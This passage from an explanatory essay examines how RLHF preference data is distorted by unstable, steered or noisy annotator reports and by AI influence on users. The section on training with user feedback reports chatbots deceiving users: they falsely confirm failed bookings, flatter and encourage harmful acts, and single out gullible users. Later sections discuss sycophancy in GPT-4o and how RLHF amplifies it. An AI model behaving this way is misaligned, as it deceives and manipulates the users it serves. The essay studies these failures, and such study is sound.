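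This is limited evidence about training data, because the switch came after the choice, when an ordinary annotation platform would already have stored the original answer. The experiment tests whether people recognise their choice afterwards, not whether the recorded label was accurate. The switched screen also left out the other response, so participants had nothing to compare it with.

The written justifications suggest that some participants had not forgotten their original choice. In 34.5% of the switched trials, the justification matched the response they had originally chosen, while in 21% it matched the one on the screen. Most of the rest were too vague to trace to either. Some people may have remembered their reasons but trusted the screen, or not thought it worth objecting. Wu's participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, which is more direct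 evidence about the labels. The low agreement could come from unstable preferences, differences between people, or pairs in which the two responses were similarly good.

Wu also tested fifteen AI judges, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, all much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. After a judge had chosen a response and explained why, the experimenter thanked it for choosing the other one. Nine judges accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

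Pressure was much more effective. When the experimenter described the choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and asked the judge to reconsider, the typical judge gave way 91.4% of the time. (This figure leaves out two models because of an error in the procedure.)

The judges had an advantage over the human participants because their earlier answers were still in the conversation. When the earlier answer was a choice without reasons, four models accepted the false attribution significantly more often, including DeepSeek-R1, whose rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. This matters most for a system that lets a judge revise its verdict after seeing someone else's opinion. It doesn't show that the judges' first verdicts were wrong.

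### Answers that change over days

A direct way to measure stability is to ask the same people the same question again later. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of their details shuffled. The results cover the 404 people who completed three to five sessions and passed every attention check.

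On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Someone answering by coin toss would depart from theirs about 34% to 38% of the time, depending on the number of sessions, so most people were not guessing. They were least consistent on pairs with many trade-offs, such as when one patient would gain more years of life but the other had more children to support.

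Some people also seemed to change how they decided. The researchers fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, and found that models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less. Many participants came to rely more on the one or two facts that mattered most to them. Fatigue could explain this, since it is easier to check one fact than eight. But they may also have worked out what they thought, much as Elster's labourer learned what city life was like. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should ignore changes caused by fatigue and follow those that come from people working out what they think, and that we cannot tell the two apart from records of choices alone.

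The benchmark preference is therefore uncertain even for someone who is honest and well informed. Her later answers are a better guide than her earlier ones if she had been reflecting, but not if she was tired in the last session. A model fitted to each person's own choices had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher in the group with the least stable answers than in the group with the most stable. In the least stable group, models trained on a single session also usually became less accurate at predicting answers as time passed.

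There is much less evidence on chatbot responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to repeat 75 comparisons of responses to their own questions. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases, rising to 73.9% when they had originally called it much better and falling to 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Stronger preferences seem to be more stable, but ten people are too few for the exact percentages to be reliable.

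### A weak preference or none?

The main reply to this evidence is that variable answers can still express a preference. In a random utility model, the value a person puts on each option has a fixed part and a part that varies from one occasion to the next, and the person picks whichever option has the highest value at the time. The Bradley-Terry formula is a model of this kind. Under it, someone who picks response A over response B 75% of the time has a weak but real preference for A, equivalent to a reward gap of about 1.1. On this view, reward training already accounts for inconsistency, and the amount of inconsistency helps to show how strong the preference is.

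The repeated comparisons fit this account, but they fit another equally well. If people have a favourite in every pair and pick it 80% of the time, two judgments will agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, which is the observed rate (ignoring ties). If people instead have a completely firm preference in 36% of the pairs and choose at random between the two options in the other 64%, two judgments will also agree in 36% + 32% = 68% of cases. Asking a third time wouldn't help, because all three answers would agree 52% of the time under both explanations. With a fourth judgment the rates differ slightly, at 41% under the first explanation and 44% under the second.

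Ghafouri and colleagues accept the random utility account for many constructed preferences, and agree that training on them can be defensible. But they argue that the model fails to separate these preferences from non-attitudes, where there is no preference for the variation to reveal, and from systematic variation, where answers depend on features that a reward should not learn, such as wording or order. They think more elaborate noise models, with separate settings for each annotator or item, are also inadequate because the different types of response need different treatment.

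Random answers shrink the reward gaps but don't reverse the ranking if they are about equally common for every pair. Suppose half the annotators prefer A to B and pick it 90% of the time, while the other half answer at random. A then wins 70% of the comparisons. The fitted reward gap falls from about 2.2 for the first group alone to 0.85 for all annotators, so the reward understates how strongly the first group prefers A, but A stays ahead.

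Systematic differences in wording can reverse the recorded preference. If everyone in the disease experiment had read the version about lives saved, a random utility model would have treated the effect of the wording as part of the value of the certain result. If half had read each version, the certain result would have received 47% of the choices, which looks like near-indifference even though the two wordings produced large, opposite majorities. Measuring the effect requires varying the wording and recording which version each person saw.

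Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency is biased in one direction, because the more consistent annotators in PluriHarms rated prompts about 13 points more harmful. This is not strong evidence, because they measured consistency by how much a person's ratings varied across different prompts on the same theme. If someone rates nearly every prompt on a theme close to 100, their ratings have little room to vary.

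Group preferences can be very stable even when individual preferences are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its annotations into random halves and estimated the preferences from each half. The reliability was about 0.97, where 1 is perfect, which is evidence against such data being mostly noise. The researchers also randomised the order of the responses, which should average out any preference for the one on the left. But both halves came from the same interface, so any effect it had on everyone would appear in both. If Tversky and Kahneman had split their first group in two, each half would probably have favoured the certain result by about 72% to 28%, and neither would have helped predict the second group's choices.

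## What happens when an AI system shapes the preferences it is trained on?

A developer turns people's reports into a reward and trains a model on it. People then use the model, and some of them come to want or believe different things. Their next reports reflect those changes, so the aggregation rule affects its own future input. A badly worded question also distorts annotators' answers, but the distortion is the same whatever the developer later does with those answers.

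In the earlier notation, the reward was f(g(b)), where b stands for people's benchmark preferences, g for the process that turns them into reports, and f for the aggregation rule. Now let p₁ be the profile of reports in one round of training and p₂ the profile in the next. If "train" stands for the step from a reward to a model, then

p₂ = g(b, train(f(p₁))).

The rule f now influences the reports it takes as input. An auditor who applies an axiom still checks each round separately, comparing f(p₁) with p₁ and f(p₂) with p₂, and does not examine how p₁ led to p₂.

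Suppose six of ten people prefer agreeable answers and four prefer blunt ones. Majority consistency requires a reward that ranks agreeable answers higher. After a year with the resulting model, the other four have got used to agreeable answers and now prefer them too. In the next round all ten agree, so unanimity requires the ranking that only a majority wanted before. If the developer had used a random dictatorship, which would have produced blunt answers 40% of the time, the four might have kept their preference for bluntness. Both procedures satisfy unanimity in both rounds, even though they may leave people with different preferences.

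The feedback loop between a model and the preferences it learns from is strongest when developers train the model on ratings from its own users. Paid annotators may see the model only in the comparisons they judge, though many presumably use chatbots outside work.

### Preferences that a system can change

Engineers usually model a system that acts step by step as a Markov decision process. It has a set of situations (states), a set of actions, probabilities for where each action leads, and one fixed reward function that scores every step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended this model to people who change. They add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how the person judges events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Two functions then describe each step:

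T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) and R_θ(s, a, s′).

T gives the probability that action a, taken in situation s when the person is in cognitive state θ, leads to situation s′ and cognitive state θ′. R_θ is the score that a person in state θ gives to the step. An action can therefore change both the situation and the cognitive state of the person who scores it.

In their main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure makes him a believer, and he stops believing if the system does nothing. As a non-believer, Bob rates each exposure at −100, but as a believer he would rate it at 100. If we count doing nothing as 0 in either state, three steps give these totals when Bob starts as a non-believer.

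| Who rates the steps | Shows conspiracy theories every time | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 300 | 0 |

Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, because no course of action is best under every set of preferences the person could have. They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

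| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Favours turning people into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Favours influence even more, since earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock those preferences in, or lead people into a life they come to hate |
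| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Rules out improving on that course, and can still favour influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, with a ban on changing how preferences evolve | Often permits little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring the future | Can still favour influence, and makes the system less capable |
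| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and the system may still push people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could have, each with a veto | Often permits only inaction |

Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time resemble the real-time objective. Ordinary RLHF is closest to the final objective, because annotators judge a response after reading it, when flattery or an authoritative tone may already have influenced them.

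The initial objective protects Bob if he starts as a non-believer, but if he starts as a believer, it rewards the system for keeping him one and for winning him back if he drifts away. Retraining on fresh reports may not help, because Bob the believer will ask for more of the same. The initial objective can also favor changing people. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. Judged by his initial ambition, the system should push him into poetry, where he would rate every further step at −10.

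Making a system plan less far ahead doesn't solve the problem either. It would protect Bob, because influencing him produces a gain only from the third step. But a recommender that looks only one step ahead won't account for the later loss of trust, so it will choose clickbait, which people enjoy briefly and then resent.

If we take an annotator's benchmark preference to be what she would want when informed and free, it is a privileged reward in this scheme. The numbers don't determine which state a designer should privilege. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can also describe a case where the influence looks desirable. For example, the system might pester Bob to practise the piano, which he hates at first and later loves, and the table of totals could be the same.

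Their own proposal, ParetoUD, tries to do without that choice. Write EU_θ(π) for how well policy π does by the preferences in θ. The system may follow π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ,

and among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other passing policy improves on for some θ without making things worse for another. This comes close to applying the unanimity axiom to a single person's possible selves. It protects Bob, but it would also forbid the piano lessons, because the Bob who hates practising has a veto too. Carroll and colleagues accept that the test is often too cautious, and they suggest that when only inaction passes, developers might ask whether to build the system at all.

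Their model assumes that the designer knows everyone's reward functions and how they change, which no designer does. They reasonably think this assumption strengthens the result, because the problem remains even with perfect knowledge.

### Limits on influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) start from the same model but think that ParetoUD would recommend inaction in most real situations. They argue that any system people use regularly will shape what they want, so designers should limit that influence instead of trying to prevent it. They propose five constraints. A system should not set people's short-term wants against their deeper values, change their preferences too far or too fast, or increase their factual errors. It should also leave them satisfied with the result when they look back, and keep their options open when it is unsure what they want.

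The limit on the amount of change is the most precise. Let π be the system's policy and π₀ a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, for a teaching system, a human tutor. The influence at time t is the distance between the preferences we would expect under each:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]).

Each Δ(t) must stay below a maximum step, and their sum must stay within a total limit. These limits would catch a system that radicalises Bob in a weekend. They would miss one that was equally likely to push him to either of two opposite extremes, because the expected preferences might not move at all. They also don't distinguish a sudden change caused by learning something important from one caused by a trick.

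The requirement that people endorse the outcome has a different weakness. Kanwal and Tran judge endorsement by people's final preferences, and Bob the believer would endorse everything that had happened to him. Ruling out his case therefore depends mainly on the constraint on factual error, which needs an outside standard of evidence and deliberately excludes moral disagreement.

Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch. They leave open how to measure preferences, where to set the limits and which baseline to use, and they concede that a baseline of no intervention works poorly for people whose existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to a whole population, and models how sticking closely to current values interacts with a changing environment and with who influences whom.

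### Training on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested what happens when a developer repeatedly trains a chatbot on its users' ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model. In each round, it talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave its replies a thumbs up or down. The researchers then trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations before the next round.

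Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings tested. When users wanted approval for violence, theft or drug use, the chatbot learned to encourage them. It agreed with users' political views, however extreme. When a booking tool failed without the user seeing, the chatbot said the booking had gone through. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead gave better ratings afterwards.

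Only the last setting contains the full loop, in which the chatbot changes the user in a way that raises the chatbot's later ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic because users have a good experience whenever they choose the harmful option. In the other settings, the chatbot mostly learned to exploit users' existing tastes and blind spots.

Not all users are so easy to exploit, so the team ran the first setting again with a mixture of users. Most came across as independent and rewarded sound advice, while the rest came across as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were in the gullible group, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. The users' ratings didn't reveal the problem because both groups approved of the responses they received.

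Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language often hardly changed after training, and when 2% of users were gullible, the difference disappeared. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the scores but did little to reduce the behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, though, the trained model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead tried to talk users out of booking, which is harder to spot.

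The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers wrote the users' weaknesses into their instructions, so the results show what the incentive can produce but not how often it does so in practice. The models are also old and small by the standards of late 2026, though larger ones (up to 27 billion parameters) behaved similarly. Williams and colleagues expect feedback from paid annotators to be safer in one respect, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it and so can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

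### The GPT-4o update

Five months later, a similar signal contributed to a failure in a real product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

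OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. It called this an early assessment and did not publish a test that isolated the effect of the ratings.

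OpenAI's checks before the release also failed. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it required before a release measured flattery. It also gave the new model to a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. The user trial measured much the same thing as the new training signal, which was whether users approved, so it would favour a flattering model if users approved of flattery.

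In this case, users' approval shaped a model. The case doesn't show whether the model also changed what users approved of, and a few days of release were hardly long enough to find out. The best evidence on such changes comes from experiments on persuasion.

### How much do AI systems change people's opinions?

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had them chat by text with a human or AI persuader for about 14 minutes, and asked again. A control group chatted about something neutral. The AI systems beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the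 Children. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by 21.

The AI's advantage came largely from writing more and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

Among people who answered again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4 (indistinguishable from zero). Earlier election studies found that about half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025).

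The most direct evidence against large effects in ordinary use is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), in which 3,160 people received a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group had a normal chatbot, then a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert argument moved opinion by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21, compared with people who had only the normal chatbot.

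Kalla had also worked on one of the studies that found strong effects, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). In it, Chen, Kalla and Le compared seven models with standard campaign advertisements in surveys of 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive. The results are compatible because a survey participant has agreed to spend several minutes on a political argument, whereas a chatbot's user mostly wants help with something else and can't be forced to stay and debate. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) likewise finds no evidence that the large effects predicted by studies occur outside them.

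Suppose annotators start out evenly divided between two responses that take opposite sides on a policy. Shifting 1% of them to one side creates a gap of only 0.04 in the learned Bradley-Terry reward, while shifting 21% creates a gap of about 0.9. Small shifts might also add up over many rounds of training, but fading limits the total. If each month adds 1 point and half of the accumulated effect survives to the next month, the total levels off at 2 points.

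That calculation assumes that the model's influence is equally strong in every round. In a real loop, each model trains on reports that its predecessor has shifted, so the influence could grow, or it could weaken if people get tired of it. We can't determine which from the experiments, because they used models with fixed instructions and measured opinions about policies, candidates and charity. The most important question for training is whether people who use a model for months start to judge responses by that model's habits. They might come to expect its length, tone or readiness to agree without changing anything they would call an opinion.

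### Changing a population's values on purpose

The loop can run without anyone intending it, but if powerful AI systems are going to follow a population's combined values, people also have a reason to change those values deliberately. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024), written for the think tank Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, catalogues ways to do this. Combining people's values requires deciding whose values count, how to measure them and how to put them together. A designer can bias each of these decisions by counting only allies, asking loaded questions, or grouping people the way a politician gerrymanders districts.

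Outsiders can leave the design alone and change the population. Baum's starkest example is an actor who kills everybody who holds rival values, after which a system that follows all living people will follow the survivors. The survivors' reports would be sincere, and the unanimity axiom would require the system to obey them. Less violent methods include propaganda, forced assimilation and, if AI systems ever count as members of society, making many copies of one that holds the right values. (Social choice theorists usually reserve the word "manipulation" for strategic misreporting, which Baum treats as one item on a longer list.)

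Baum notes that few AI systems follow society's combined values, and the violent scenarios involve systems far more powerful than those few. The milder methods don't require such powerful systems. A company that wants its chatbot to favour a particular view can hire annotators who already hold it, or write guidelines that lead annotators towards it. The reward would then faithfully match the annotators' reports.

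Baum defines manipulation so broadly that it includes teaching ethics, which changes people's values in a direction the teacher favours. He chose this definition to show that designers need some way to tell good manipulation from bad. He argues that they cannot get it from society's combined values, since those values depend on which manipulations have already happened. A designer could instead make the judgment before combining people's reported preferences, by appealing to existing law, to principles about who should have a vote, or to an ethical theory independent of what people currently want.

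### Persuasion or manipulation?

A common way to distinguish persuasion from manipulation is by method. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as getting around that process by deceiving them. By this standard, a chatbot that says a failed booking went through is manipulating the user, and one that gives sound evidence for a policy is persuading.

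Hackenburg and colleagues' results make the line harder to apply, since an argument made entirely of reasons can still persuade mainly because people don't have time to check them. Their AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but people's sense that the system had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and left people feeling that they had learned just as much.

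Another test is whether the influence persists once the person knows about it. Colburn's account of autonomy suggests this test, since it condemns influences that work only while the person is unaware of them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which some people learned before chatting that the chatbot was meant to persuade them and saw its exact instructions. This disclosure made the chatbot less persuasive on all 60 policies tested, by at least 2 points on each, while a simple label had little effect. Some of the chatbot's influence therefore depended on people not knowing its purpose. But people may also discount a good argument because they know someone wants to convince them, so the drop doesn't measure how much of the influence was illegitimate.

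Secrecy is also a poor predictor of how much an influence changes the reports. In the eight-week experiment, the chatbot that hid its purpose barely changed anyone's reports.

Asking people whether they approve of a change in their preferences helps only if we ask them at the right time. The gullible users in Williams and colleagues' simulations approved after the change, and so would Bob the believer. Requiring approval beforehand as well would exclude the cases where the person objected in advance, but it would also exclude much of education.

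The tests can lead to very different conclusions about the same case, as with the women near Mahabubnagar whom Nussbaum described. A strict limit on how far preferences may move from what they would have been without intervention could well have ruled out the government programme that led these women to demand clean water. But the programme gave them true information, and they were glad of the result. An AI system that gave people in a similar position the same information would also change their later comparisons, which would probably be better evidence of what they want than their earlier ones.

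## What does a reward that passes the axioms inherit from corrupted reports?

An aggregation rule treats a report the same way whatever corrupted it. The effect on the reward depends on whether the errors mostly favour the same responses or favour different ones and partly cancel. A few errors that all favour one response can therefore do more harm than many errors that favour no response in particular.

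### Random and steered errors

Suppose 70% of annotators really prefer response A to response B, but a share e of the reports flip at random. Some people who prefer A enter B, and some who prefer B enter A. A's share of the reports is then

0.7(1 − e) + 0.3e = 0.7 − 0.4e.

A stays ahead until e reaches one half, when the reports are no better than coin tosses.

Now suppose that something steers a share e of the annotators to B, whatever they prefer. It might be a leading question, a false belief they share or a chatbot they all use. People who already preferred B enter the same report as before, so A's share is

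0.7(1 − e),

and B leads once e passes 2/7, or about 29%. At that point only 20% of the reports are wrong, because the other people under this influence would have picked B anyway.

The Bradley-Terry reward gap is the logarithm of the ratio of A's share to B's. With no error it is 0.85. At e = 0.3, random error leaves a gap of 0.32 in A's favour, while steered error produces a gap of −0.04, which puts B ahead. Majority consistency requires A above B in the first case and B above A in the second, and the fitted reward satisfies the axiom in both cases.

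Collecting more reports helps only against random error. When e = 0.4, random error gives B a majority about 21% of the time with 101 annotators and less than 1% of the time with 1,001. Steered error gives B a majority about 95% of the time with 101 annotators and almost always with 1,001.

Random error also makes the unanimity axiom easier to satisfy. If ten annotators all prefer A and each has a 10% chance of entering the wrong answer, they will all report A only 35% of the time. The rest of the time, the axiom does not constrain the reward for that pair.

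Random error can still change a ranking if it affects some pairs more than others. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts typically produce more disagreement, and some pairs of responses to the same prompt may also be harder to judge. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer A to B, 90% prefer A to C and 80% prefer B to C. A wins 72.5% of its comparisons on average and B wins 62.5%. If 30% of the reports on A and C flip, perhaps because those two are hard to compare, A's share against C falls to 66% and its average to 60.5%. Bradley-Terry training now ranks B first, although majorities still prefer A to each of the others. An audit would show that the reward violates majority consistency, but it would show the same violation if annotators sincerely held the preferences they reported.

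Annotators may err in the same direction because they work under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. In one of their illustrations, this shift affects a fifth of judgments and makes annotators 15 percentage points more likely to choose the favoured reply in those cases, which raises its overall share by 3 points. If that share started at 50%, the reward gap becomes 0.12.

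That shift is the same size whether the annotators' judgments are independent or correlated, but correlation reduces the information each extra annotator adds. If 1,000 people work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their judgments are only as informative as those of about 48 independent people. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present all this as a hypothesis, and nobody has measured the effect in a real training dataset.

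### How training magnifies a small gap

A gap of 0.12 seems negligible, but in the idealised case described earlier, training multiplies the odds of producing A and not B by

exp(β · [r(A) − r(B)]),

where β is again the strength of optimisation. Because the Bradley-Terry gap for a single pair is the logarithm of the ratio of votes, this factor equals the ratio of votes raised to the power β. With β = 10, a vote of 53 to 47 multiplies the odds by 3.3. A model that started by producing the two responses equally often would then produce the favoured one 77% of the time.

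The table shows the same calculation for the 70% example, with β = 10 and again with a model that initially produces A and B equally often.

| Share e | Random error: reward gap | Random error: A's share of output | Steered error: reward gap | Steered error: A's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | over 99.9% | 0.85 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 99.9% | 0.53 | 99.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 99.3% | 0.24 | 91.8% |
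| 0.3 | 0.32 | 96.2% | −0.04 | 40.1% |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 83.2% | −0.32 | 3.8% |

Strong optimisation nearly hides random error. A model trained on reports with 30% flipped still produces A 96% of the time. But strong optimisation amplifies steered error once B is ahead in the reports. As e rises from 0.2 to 0.4, A's share of the reports falls from 56% to 42%, while its share of the output falls from 92% to 4%. These figures depend heavily on β, and real training only approximates the ideal formula.

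Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a condition for when this process makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. For a given prompt, some of the starting model's responses agree with the belief and the rest correct it. Training makes agreement more common exactly when the average of exp(β·r) is higher among the agreeing responses than among the corrections. When β is small, comparing the two groups' average rewards is enough.

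How often the trained model agrees with the false belief also depends on the starting model. Suppose annotators prefer the answer that agrees with it 55% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 0.2. With β = 10, a model that agreed with the belief 20% of the time before training will agree 65% of the time afterwards, while one that agreed 1% of the time will reach only 7%.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap back to the annotators. For each pair of an agreeing response and a correction, they take the log-odds that an annotator prefers the agreeing response, then average over all pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the annotators' choices exactly, the reward is higher on average for agreeing responses than for corrections if and only if this average is positive.

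Training can make agreement less common even when agreement is preferred in most pairs. For example, suppose there are one agreeing response and ten equally common corrections, and the agreeing response beats nine of them by 60 to 40 but loses to the tenth by 99 to 1. Its average log-odds of winning are −0.09, so a little training would make agreement less common.

To see how often real rewards favour agreement, the team added a user's mistaken view to factual questions. For each question, they had a language model write 64 responses agreeing with the view and 64 correcting it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The team also had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of responses grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the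 reward favoured it and less common on the others, so the same optimisation makes a model more accurate where the reward favours corrections.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing agreement. To apply this penalty, a developer has to detect which responses agree with a false belief, and the comparisons don't contain that information. If most annotators preferred agreement, the corrected reward could fail majority consistency on their reports, even though it would be more truthful.

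### Flipping labels on purpose

Wu, whose participants rarely noticed when a screen swapped their choices, also tested how wrong labels affect reward models. Wu took 160,800 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of conversations, and flipped between 10% and 50% of the labels at random. Wu then trained two small reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters.

The reward margin, the average gap between preferred and rejected responses in held-out data, halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. (In the 70% example, random error halves the gap at about 24%.) Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer could easily miss. Yet the model trained on those labels disagreed with the original model on 11% of the test pairs, so the changes must have corrected almost as many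 errors as they introduced.

Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest margins left most of the signal intact, while flipping the 30% with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. After the small-margin flips, the smaller model disagreed with its original version on 40% of the test pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were flipped at random. Wu suggests that a reward model learns mostly from close pairs. The result is still surprising, because the Bradley-Terry penalty is largest when a model confidently disagrees with a label, as it would on a clear pair whose label had been flipped. If the result holds more widely, it is a problem for annotation, because people's answers are also least stable on close pairs.

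Random errors in the labels biased the reward towards longer responses. Flipping 30% of the labels raised the correlation between a response's length and its reward from 0.16 to 0.29. Even with 50% flipped, which leaves the labels with no information about quality, the reward model still tended to rank longer responses higher.

Wu also tested the rewards by using them to choose responses. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. Wu then scored the picks with the reward model trained on the original labels. When half the labels had been wrong, the chosen responses were no better than random ones, although the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more responses. That rise is not evidence of better responses, because the highest of 64 scores can never be lower than the highest of the first 32.

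Wu's percentages describe corruption added to a dataset that was already noisy. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates that 39% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF are noisy. If that means 39% of the labels are wrong, each random flip had a 39% chance of correcting a mistake, and flipping 10% of the labels would have raised the error rate only to about 41%.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also suggests that reward models can tolerate a lot of random error. It trained reward models on graded comparisons after replacing some or all of the labels with random ones. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, accuracy was 80% when a quarter of the labels were random and 72% when three quarters were. It fell to 53%, close to chance, only when all the labels were random.

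A different training loss can even remove the effect of random flips in theory, as *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals a constant K for every reward gap z. If a share e of the labels flip, the expected loss on a comparison becomes

(1 − e)·ℓ(z) + e·ℓ(−z) = (1 − 2e)·ℓ(z) + eK.

The last term doesn't depend on the reward, so as long as e is below one half, the reward that minimises this loss is the same as the one that would minimise it with clean labels. The same holds for an annotator who leans towards whichever response appears first, provided the order is random.

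It doesn't extend to steered error. At e = 0.3 in the 70% example, 49% of the reports favour A and 51% favour B, and a symmetric loss will favour B because it treats these reports the same as sincere ones. Wu's experiments don't cover this case either, since none steered labels towards a particular kind of response.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

A developer might try to get a sounder reward by leaving out annotators whose answers vary too much. Ghafouri and colleagues tried this on the harm ratings in PluriHarms, a dataset of 150 prompts with 100 ratings each (*PluriHarms*, 2026). They repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether its harm rating was above 50 out of 100. They report that removing the less consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

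Their appendix gives separate counts. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels drawn only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and panels drawn only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7%). The headline figure may therefore combine the two. The dataset's designers also deliberately chose many borderline prompts, and verdicts close to the threshold flip easily. A randomly chosen half of the annotators would probably have reversed some verdicts too, but the researchers did not run that comparison.

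Even so, the choice of annotators affects the result. The more consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings, so a reward based on their answers would treat more prompts as harmful. That might be an improvement if they had thought harder about the prompts, but consistent answers alone don't show that they had.

No one has shown that the filtered verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues call the benefit for reward models an open empirical question. The axioms don't help answer it, because one reward can satisfy them on the full set of ratings and another on the filtered set, and the two may differ on which prompts are harmful.

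### Welfare guarantees and what they assume

Social choice theory also offers guarantees about how well off people will be. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines the distortion of a training method as the highest average utility that any permitted model could give users, divided by the average utility they get from the trained model, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average utility that was possible.

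In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses x over y with probability

σ(η · [u(x) − u(y)]).

The parameter η sets how reliably people choose what they prefer. If someone would pick the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, η is about 4.6. When each user provides one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

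(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is about 2.34 for this value of η. Some loss is unavoidable because comparisons don't fully reveal how much people care.

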